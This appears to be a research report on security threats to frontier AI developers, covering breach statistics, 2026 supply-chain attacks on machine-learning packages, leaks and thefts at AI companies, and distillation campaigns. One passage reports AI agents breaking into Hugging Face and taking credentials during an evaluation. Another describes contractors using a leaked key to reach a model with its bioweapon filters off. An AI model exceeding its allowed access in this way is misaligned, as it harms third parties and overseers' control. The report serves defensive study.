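Insiders seem rare by comparison. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 of the breaches Verizon recorded, just under 4%. The most common motive was convenience, as when someone emails work files to a personal account. Espionage was the motive in 4% of the misuse cases where Verizon knew the motive, so the data can contain no more than about 30 insider spies. But misuse of legitimate access is hard to detect, so the low count is only weak evidence against RAND's warning about insiders.

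### How states get in

States do use commodity weaknesses. Verizon's category of basic web application attacks covers break-ins that take few steps and mostly rely on stolen credentials or unpatched flaws. Espionage was the motive in 23% of these breaches, compared with 12% in the category for complex, multi-stage intrusions. Ransomware makes up most of the complex category and lowers espionage's share of it, so the comparison doesn't show that spies prefer simple attacks. But the 23% supports NCSC's point that skilled attackers use simple methods too.

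Mandiant similarly found that some intruders stayed inside networks for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials instead of custom malware. Both criminals and spies also used the victim's own administrative tools, which makes the intruders harder to distinguish from staff.

It is harder to say how often states use these methods, because the figures on how breaches begin mix states with criminals. One approach is to look at places where states are especially active. In government bodies, where state-affiliated attackers appeared in 35% of the breaches with a known outside attacker, 40% of breaches began with a software flaw and 8% with stolen credentials. In the Asia-Pacific region, where the state share was 36%, 42% began with a software flaw and 25% with stolen credentials. Both software-flaw figures are above the overall 31%, but so is Latin America's, at 44%, even though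 its espionage share was only 11%.

States also have methods that opportunists lack. In late 2024 a Chinese state group, Silk Typhoon, stole a key from a supplier of remote-support software and used it to get into the US Treasury. But in early 2025, Chinese-linked attackers and the Russian ransomware group Qilin both used the same zero-day in SAP's business software, weeks before it was disclosed. So even a zero-day can be a poor clue to whether the attacker is a state.

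State groups also use false identities to get jobs inside companies, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), which is based on more than 750 cases. North Korea has done this on a large scale, mainly to collect salaries. Verizon cites other researchers who found North Korean workers applying for jobs in AI, but it could not confirm suggestions that these workers also help state hackers gain access.

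These are all cases that somebody noticed. A state that logs in with a stolen password may be easier to catch than one that uses a zero-day on a device nobody monitors. If so, the known cases make states look more reliant on simple methods than they are. The evidence supports planning for states that exploit common weaknesses, but not assuming that fixing those weaknesses would stop them.

### The intrusions nobody finds

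Suppose that in one year opportunists break into 1,000 companies and states break into 10. If victims detect 80% of the opportunistic intrusions and 20% of the state ones, the record will contain 800 opportunistic intrusions and 2 state ones. Opportunistic intrusions will look 400 times as common as state intrusions, although they are 100 times as common.

Because there are so few state cases, the record could also miss all of them. If each of the 10 state intrusions has an independent 20% chance of detection, there is about an 11% chance that none will be recorded. An analyst would need to know the detection rate to correct the total. Two known cases would suggest 10 intrusions at a detection rate of 20%, but 40 at 5%.

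If the same made-up detection rates applied to Verizon's real figures, states would rise from 15% of classified breaches by outsiders to about 41% of the true total. Nobody knows the real rates, so 41% is not an estimate, but it shows how much states' share depends on detection rates, which the datasets can't measure.

States are probably harder to detect. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Spies have no reason to make contact. The median time before discovery was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases, but 122 days for espionage. Intrusions involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. These figures include only discovered intrusions, so the average for all state intrusions may well be longer.

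Slow detection also affects the figures on entry methods. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so if they discover an intrusion after a year, they may be unable to tell how the intruder got in. Mandiant's percentages exclude such cases, so its table of entry methods probably under-represents the most patient attackers.

### Whose breaches the data include

Mandiant's data covers only the companies that hire it. Technology companies were its most common clients in 2025, while financial firms had led for the previous two years. That could reflect a change in attackers' interests or only in who hired Mandiant. A developer with a large security team might investigate a breach itself, and if it told no one, neither dataset would include the case.

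Verizon draws on a wider range of sources, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Espionage was the motive in 36% of breaches in the Asia-Pacific region and only 3% in North America, where most frontier developers are based. Verizon attributes part of the high Asia-Pacific figure to which organisations in the region send it data. The North American figure could be skewed in the same way, so it is weak evidence that developers there face little risk from spies.

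Some of the breaches attributed to criminals may be invented. Verizon's data include lists of victims that ransomware gangs publish to build a reputation, along with better evidence. When Verizon compared these lists with payments to the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets, the median gang had payments matching about 9% of its claimed victims. In a separate set of ransomware cases, 31% of victims paid. Part of the gap exists because some victims who pay quickly never appear on the lists, but Verizon suspects that many of the listed attacks never happened.

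Attribution adds more uncertainty. Outsiders were responsible for roughly 19,700 of the breaches in Verizon's data, and Verizon could identify the type of attacker in about 16,500 of them. If none of the remaining 3,200 involved a state, the true share of known breaches involving states would be about 13%. If all of them did, it would be about 29%. This range generously assumes that every existing attribution is correct, even though criminals and states share tools and sometimes exploit the same flaws. Motive doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because some attackers who are after money work for a government. North Korean hackers, for example, stole a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

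The main limitation is that there are very few frontier developers. Ten breaches at such companies would make up less than 0.05% of Verizon's total, too few to change any of its percentages. Figures for whole industries are a poor substitute. The summary edition of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists espionage as the motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, 16% in the information sector, 5% in professional services and 3% in finance. An AI developer might belong in the information sector because it publishes software, or in professional services because it does research, and the choice would change its apparent risk of espionage by a factor of about three. Most companies in either sector also have nothing that a state would want as much as a frontier model.

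### Counting breaches and measuring harm

The statistics can establish which weaknesses attackers try most. Unpatched software and stolen credentials rank near the top in both datasets. Mistakes in attribution barely affect this finding's usefulness, because a developer has to secure an exposed server no matter who might attack it. The exact ranking may change, since both datasets end in 2025 and Verizon acknowledges that AI could let attackers exploit many more flaws at once.

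Breach statistics don't show which attack would harm a developer most, because they count every breach equally. A hacked email account at a small firm adds as much to the total as the 2025 ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the carmaker's production for five weeks and did an estimated £1.9 billion of damage. The Jaguar case also shows that criminals can do damage on this scale, so a rare state attack would not necessarily be the worst.

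State attacks can do harm that is harder to measure in money. In another 2025 case, a state group had long-term access to the systems where F5, a maker of network equipment, develops its products. The group took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed, which could help it break into the networks of F5's customers. No theft of a frontier model's weights had become public by the end of that year, so a developer has no public case from which to estimate what such a theft would cost.

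## What have attacks on machine-learning software shown?

Individual incidents show more about how attackers reach AI companies than breach statistics do, because the statistics include too few of these companies. In 2026 attackers repeatedly hid malicious code in free software that AI companies use, and it reached at least two model developers, OpenAI and Mistral. The attackers let the code spread to anyone who downloaded the software, and it mostly searched for passwords and keys, not model weights. In several cases the attackers then used what they stole against particular companies.

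### Why AI development is exposed

AI developers rely on thousands of packages of reusable code that other people publish. Each package can require others, so a company runs code from people it has never heard of. Most AI researchers program in Python, whose main public source of packages is the Python Package Index (PyPI). According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 700–800 new projects appear there every day, and its staff depend partly on outside researchers to spot the malicious ones.

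LiteLLM is a popular AI package that lets a program use AI services from many companies. People and automated systems install it 15–20 million times a week. Other AI packages depend on LiteLLM and install it automatically, so a company can be running it without having chosen it.

Build systems, which automatically assemble, test and publish a company's software, are another weak point. They constantly download outside code and hold the keys for publishing under the company's name, so a malicious package that gets into one may be able to steal those keys.

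Model files can also carry malicious code. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving models, can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when someone loads the file. Security researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Newer formats such as safetensors store only data, which removes this risk.

AI work also runs on clusters, which are groups of machines that share a job. Ray, a popular program for managing clusters, was designed for private networks, so anyone who can reach an exposed Ray cluster from the internet may be able to run programs on it. Attackers have used such clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Pillar's decoys showed that attackers also search for other exposed AI servers.

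### How one stolen key led to the next

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP broke into several software projects, using keys stolen from earlier victims to reach new ones. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the campaign to Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. According to the security and web-hosting company Akamai (2026), the group next attacked the security tool KICS on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and the communications package Telnyx on 27 March.

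LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's understanding of what went wrong. The build system was not set to use a particular version of Trivy, and it ran Trivy in the same environment as everything else. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the keys for publishing LiteLLM, which were stored there. TeamPCP then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, without changing the project's main source code.

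These versions searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. They sent what they found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone using the project owner's account closed a public discussion of the attack, while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

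PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It put the total exposure at two hours and 32 minutes, whereas LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. Over PyPI's longer period, the rate would be about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate, which is plausible because many users request a specific older version and would not have received the malicious ones.

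One victim put the number of affected companies in the thousands. That is much smaller than the number of downloads, since one build system may download the same package many times a day.

### The attacks that reached OpenAI and Mistral

On 31 March, a week after the LiteLLM attack, hackers poisoned Axios, a general-purpose package that programs use to communicate over the web. They took over a maintainer's account and published two versions that installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google blamed a North Korean group.

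OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) disclosed that one of the company's build systems had downloaded and run a poisoned version of Axios. The system prepared OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, and had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. With that certificate, an attacker could have made malicious software look like a genuine OpenAI product. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran, but replaced it anyway.

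OpenAI blamed two mistakes in the system's settings. The system used a movable label to choose some of its code, so that code could change without anyone at OpenAI approving it. It also accepted new packages immediately, without a waiting period in which someone might discover they were malicious.

TeamPCP launched another large attack on 11 May. SecurityWeek reported that the group published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of web-development tools. By the end of the day, more than 170 packages from various projects carried malware. The malware was a worm, which spread by itself from each infected machine.

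The worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers reached some of the internal code repositories these employees could open and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories contained certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in about six weeks. It found no evidence that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or taken customer data or intellectual property. These are OpenAI's own conclusions, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

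After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing a waiting period for new packages across the company. The two infected devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI said would have blocked the download. In this case, a simple measure against opportunists would have protected a frontier developer, but it was hard to apply to every machine quickly enough.

The worm infected a developer's device at Mistral and published malicious versions of the company's packages, which stayed online for a few hours. Mistral (2026) reported that some of these did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials from the Linux machines that ran it.

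TeamPCP then advertised what it described as five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code for no more than $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that Mistral had confirmed the attackers got into a code management system. Mistral said they hadn't reached its core code, hosted services or research environments. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that there was no public evidence that the files were genuine.

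In the Mistral case, what outsiders learned depended on which statement they read. In its technical advisory, Mistral mentioned an infected device and said there was no impact on "global infrastructure", but didn't disclose that attackers had entered a code-management system. The asking price was very low for a model developer's secrets, which might mean that the files weren't worth much or that TeamPCP couldn't find buyers.

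### What the attackers wanted

Most of these attacks were attempts to steal credentials. An early example is the fake PyTorch component that was available from 25 to 30 December 2022 and affected Linux users who installed PyTorch's nightly test versions. PyTorch found that it collected up to 1,000 files from a user's home folder, along with the keys for logging in to other machines. Its creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to the cloud-security company Wiz (2022), but the victims had no way to check.

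The fake component could only upload files smaller than 100 kilobytes, so it could not have stolen a one-terabyte file of model weights, which is about ten million times larger. Keys are small and quick to send, so they are a better target for software that runs on thousands of unknown machines. The lack of stolen weights in such attacks is therefore only weak evidence that nobody wants them. A key stolen this way might still help someone reach the weights later.

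Some attackers wanted computing power. In December 2024, malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, used people's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

In October 2026 an unidentified attacker combined both aims in a second attack on LiteLLM. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company had accidentally published a master key for one of its internal tools in May. It removed the file containing the key but did not cancel the key. The attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and then released a malicious version of the package. That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

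Within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz said this fitted a known type of crime, in which thieves run AI models on other people's accounts and the owners are billed. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release, so it isn't clear how many of the stolen logins worked.

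Attackers have kept using other AI packages to look for the same things. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) described a September attack aimed at keys to cloud accounts, source code and package libraries. In November someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* found that they searched for keys to Microsoft's cloud and to software build systems.

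### Who chose the victims

The main incidents all began opportunistically, because the malware infected whoever happened to install it. They differ in what the attackers did afterwards.

| Incident | Who could be infected | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, December 2022 | Linux users who installed a nightly test version | The creator claimed to have deleted the data |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Anyone who ran the poisoned scanner | TeamPCP used stolen keys to attack LiteLLM |
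| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Anyone who installed the newest version | An extortion gang claimed to have data from one victim, Mercor |
| Axios, March 2026 | Anyone who installed a poisoned version | OpenAI found no misuse of its certificate |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Anyone the worm could reach | TeamPCP offered alleged Mistral code for sale; OpenAI found no misuse of its credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Anyone who installed the newest version | The attacker tested stolen cloud logins for access to AI models |

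A supply-chain attack can target a specific package while being opportunistic about which of its users it reaches. PyPI distinguishes tampering with an established package from most of the malware it sees, which arrives as new packages with misleading names. Tampering reaches the package's existing users, so attackers have good reason to pick a popular one. TeamPCP could expect LiteLLM to have many users, including valuable companies, without knowing who they were.

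States also carry out attacks of this kind. Google's attribution of the Axios attack is one example, and *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software. North Korean hackers often want money, so this doesn't show that the group was after AI secrets. But a developer can't assume that criminals are behind an attack just because it hits thousands of companies at once.

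### How a broad attack becomes a targeted one

An attacker with thousands of stolen keys first has to find the useful ones. TeamPCP stole keys from Trivy users, including LiteLLM, and then used LiteLLM's keys to reach many more people. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group usually stole credentials quietly and then used them to attack widely used software. The October attacker instead sorted stolen logins by the AI models they gave access to.

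Attackers can also share access with groups that have other skills. After the March attacks, the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP, according to Akamai. Researchers at Wiz said TeamPCP had also begun working with Lapsus$, a gang known for stealing data and demanding money.

The clearest AI example is Mercor, which recruits experts to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

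Mercor did not answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims, and it was not clear how the gang had obtained the data. The gang might have received keys stolen through LiteLLM, or it might have broken in separately. The first explanation fits the reported partnership with TeamPCP, but it isn't proven.

The breach worried Mercor's customers because it might have exposed how they train their models. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that OpenAI continued its existing projects while it checked whether anyone had taken its training data. A developer with excellent security of its own could still lose secrets this way, to attackers who may not have been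 targeting it.

Something similar happened outside AI at GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code. In May 2026 attackers poisoned an extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) linked the extension to the copying of GitHub's private code. TeamPCP listed the code for sale, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub had no evidence of harm to customers' information stored elsewhere. Many people who install code editor extensions have nothing a criminal buyer would want, but infecting one GitHub employee gave the attackers code they could advertise as GitHub's.

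Attackers may not give a victim this attention until long after the break-in. In 2023 the Cl0p gang used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to break into hundreds of organisations at once, and its extortion attempts went on for months. LiteLLM's master key leaked in May 2026, and nobody is known to have used it until October. A company hit by a broad attack therefore needs to replace every key the malware could have reached, even if nothing happens in the first few weeks.

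There is no public data on how often this happens. In the SolarWinds case, the attackers pursued about 200 of 18,000 organisations, or roughly 1%. A frontier developer's chance of being pursued is probably much higher, because attackers who sort their victims by value are likely to rank it near the top.

### What would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM?

LiteLLM's March attack depended on a chain of weaknesses, and several ordinary defences could have broken it.

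One defense is pinning, which means telling a system to use an exact version of a package instead of the newest. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy properly, its build system would not have run the poisoned version. Pinning by version label isn't always enough. Boost Security found that TeamPCP had also changed 75 of the 76 labels on an add-on that runs Trivy in build systems, so a project that asked for an old version by its label could still have received malware. It is safer to pin a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code, which changes if anyone alters the code.

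Pinning also protected many of LiteLLM's users. Customers who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made copy with fixed versions of everything it needs, were unaffected. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations took the newest version.

Those users could have protected themselves by waiting before they installed new releases. PyPI suggests refusing any package less than three days old, and it removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM in under three hours. Waiting can delay urgent security fixes, so some update tools make an exception for them. A waiting period works only if someone discovers the malware before it ends, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed hidden for months after the malicious updates went out. It therefore protects much better against attackers who are quick and conspicuous than against a patient state.

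Isolated build machines would have helped even if LiteLLM had run the poisoned scanner. Trivy needed to read the code it was checking, but it did not need the keys used to publish releases. If the scan had run on a separate machine without those keys, the malware could not have taken them. This defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malware, so it should work better than a waiting period against a skilled attacker.

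LiteLLM's publishing keys were also permanent, so TeamPCP could use them at any time. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, gives a build system a key that soon expires, so a stolen key can't be used later. But an attacker can get around this by acting while the build is still running. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, the worm that spread in May reportedly stole temporary keys from build systems and used them to insert malware.

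Signed builds would have helped users who checked the signatures. A digital signature can show that a release came from the project's own build system. TeamPCP bypassed that system in March, so its versions would have lacked a valid signature. But most people do not check signatures by hand, so to protect them, installation tools would have to reject unsigned releases automatically.

Signatures also fail if the attacker controls the build system, because they show only where a package came from. In October LiteLLM acknowledged that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The May worm could also reportedly create valid records of origin for its packages.

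LiteLLM had improved its defences between the two attacks. Its *v1.83.0* announced a rebuilt release system with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. But the October attacker got in with the master key that had leaked in May. LiteLLM said at first that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls, though it later warned that some of its early statements were wrong. Even if that statement was right, cancelling the leaked key in May would have blocked the attacker's way in and taken little effort.

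## What attacks have been aimed at AI developers, and have weights been stolen?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker stole a frontier model's weights, but it is unclear whether an unconfirmed theft has occurred. Attackers have taken other things from AI developers, including chip designs, internal discussions and executives' email, and few of the known cases needed advanced hacking. US agencies also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by sending the models millions of requests.

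### Two leaks and a near miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding doesn't cover leaks, and weights have leaked at least twice. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it thought its answers resembled Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive then said that an early-access customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model.

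Meta and Mistral had already given the files to people outside their companies, so nobody had to break in, and better-protected servers would not have prevented the leaks. The leaks are a reason to hand out fewer copies, but they are weak evidence about whether an attacker could get weights that a developer keeps to itself.

The closest known case since December 2025 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company first reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. In an update on 9 November, the company said the intruder had reached stored keys, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

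"Incomplete" could mean half-trained models or only some of a finished model's files. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, took it to mean unfinished models. The intruder may also have accessed files without copying them, and Fireworks is not known to have confirmed that the intruder took a usable model. Since the company mainly serves models that anyone can download, its customers' weights were probably adapted versions of these. The finding about frontier models therefore still appears to hold.

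Fireworks blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group and linked the attack to the trade in stolen access to AI models, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Google's investigators have seen thieves of this kind run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in one day. The group was probably looking for keys and came across weights on the way, so criminals can end up with weights even though they may have little use for them.

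Fireworks suffered a second breach on 24 October, when an intruder reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved. Fireworks did not say who was responsible.

The damage spread to other companies. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some stored records that contained further credentials. Cursor said this led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that its marketplace served the extension for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement ties all the customers' incidents to a single intrusion.

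### Thefts by insiders and intruders

An employee carried out the best-documented theft from a frontier developer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files contained design secrets rather than model weights, and described Google's AI chips, networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

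Ding's method took no hacking skill. Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that he pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google caught him uploading other files in early December 2023, but he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google found the earlier uploads at the end of that month, about 19 months after they began. It had reviewed his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company.

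In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported.

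The case is good evidence about insiders but weak evidence about China's intelligence services. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If so, it is worrying that the theft went on for about a year at a company with Google's resources. A trained spy in the same job would presumably have done better and not advertised the technology to investors.

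A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The newspaper did not explain how the hacker got in or how OpenAI noticed. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not announce the breach or inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot verify whether they were right.

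Microsoft blamed Midnight Blizzard, a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, for an intrusion into its email that began in November 2023. The group tried common passwords on many accounts until it got into an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. From there it took over an application with broad permissions and read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. It later disclosed that the group had used secrets from the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

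Microsoft builds AI models and hosts OpenAI's, but the Russian hackers do not seem to have been after AI. According to Microsoft, they were at first looking for what the company knew about them. Their method matters more for a developer's planning than their motive, because these state hackers chose their victim but got in by guessing a password, which any opportunist could have done.

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

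### Using a model without taking it

An attacker who only wants to use a powerful model doesn't need its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of one such case. In April 2026 the company learned that a few contractors had been using Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without permission. They worked for outside vendors that label data and rate models' answers for Anthropic. The contractors exploited a flaw in their work platform to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. The key also worked for models outside their assigned work.

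The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

These contractors were a few of the roughly 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. The vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor. RAND's experts thought that only a state could realistically get an agent hired. That may be true of a developer's own staff, but if a vendor's worker can reach the same model, an attacker needs to pass only the vendor's checks.

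The damage seems to have been small, and a developer can recover from losing a key much more easily than from losing weights, because it can cancel the key. But while the key works, it can give an attacker much of what stolen weights would, namely a frontier model without some of its safeguards. Here a handful of contractors got that without the skill or money of even a criminal gang, and limits on who can copy the weights would not have stopped them.

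### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation also works through ordinary access to a model. A company writes or collects many questions, sends them to a stronger model and records the answers. It discards the poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The stronger model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The company's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, and keeps them even if the developer later closes every account involved.

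Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is controversial when a company distills a competitor's model against its terms of use. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*.

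| Company | Period | Some of the models it allegedly copied from | What it allegedly got |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | Training data for its V3 and R1 models, including for reasoning and legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | Training data for Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3, and skills in mathematics and software engineering |
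| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Better software engineering and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Better coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | Billions of tokens of data |

The agencies say the companies got around American developers' restrictions on access from China by using "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that pass on requests and hide their origin. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies tried to make the models write out their reasoning step by step, which is more useful for training than a bare answer, and they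 tested the answers for signs that an American developer was deliberately spoiling them.

This fits the definition of a targeted attack, since the companies chose particular developers and kept going after being blocked. But they didn't have to break into anything, and the cost is modest. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, a fifth of the most RAND expects a criminal gang to spend on one operation.

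Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several periods into one. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so copying from it required no disguise. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

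Anthropic had published its own figures in February 2026, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so each account might look normal by itself. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few for that, although Anthropic could count only requests to its own models.

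DeepSeek had already denied part of the accusation. During the review of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other companies' AI. A model can pick up another's habits from the public internet, so records of accounts and requests are better evidence of distillation than a resemblance between models.

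The agencies concluded that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them. The advisory is therefore mainly evidence about what companies will do to catch up.

### Why has nobody confirmed a theft of weights?

One explanation is that states have not tried very hard, because they have easier options. Their companies can distill American models, build on open ones, or hire engineers who know how the work is done. A break-in would be slower and would risk a diplomatic dispute if somebody noticed.

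The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies have probably not been receiving stolen frontier weights from their government. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. A company that had Fable 5's weights would have little reason to collect the model's answers through intermediaries. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use, in which case the companies would behave exactly as they do now.

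The other explanation is that somebody has stolen weights and kept quiet. Sarah A (2026), in *The AI in APT*, compares a stolen model to Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The British read many Enigma messages while German commanders still trusted the machine, and Britain kept the secret until the 1970s. A government with a stolen model would have similar reasons for silence, since it could study the developer's methods and safeguards while the developer suspected nothing.

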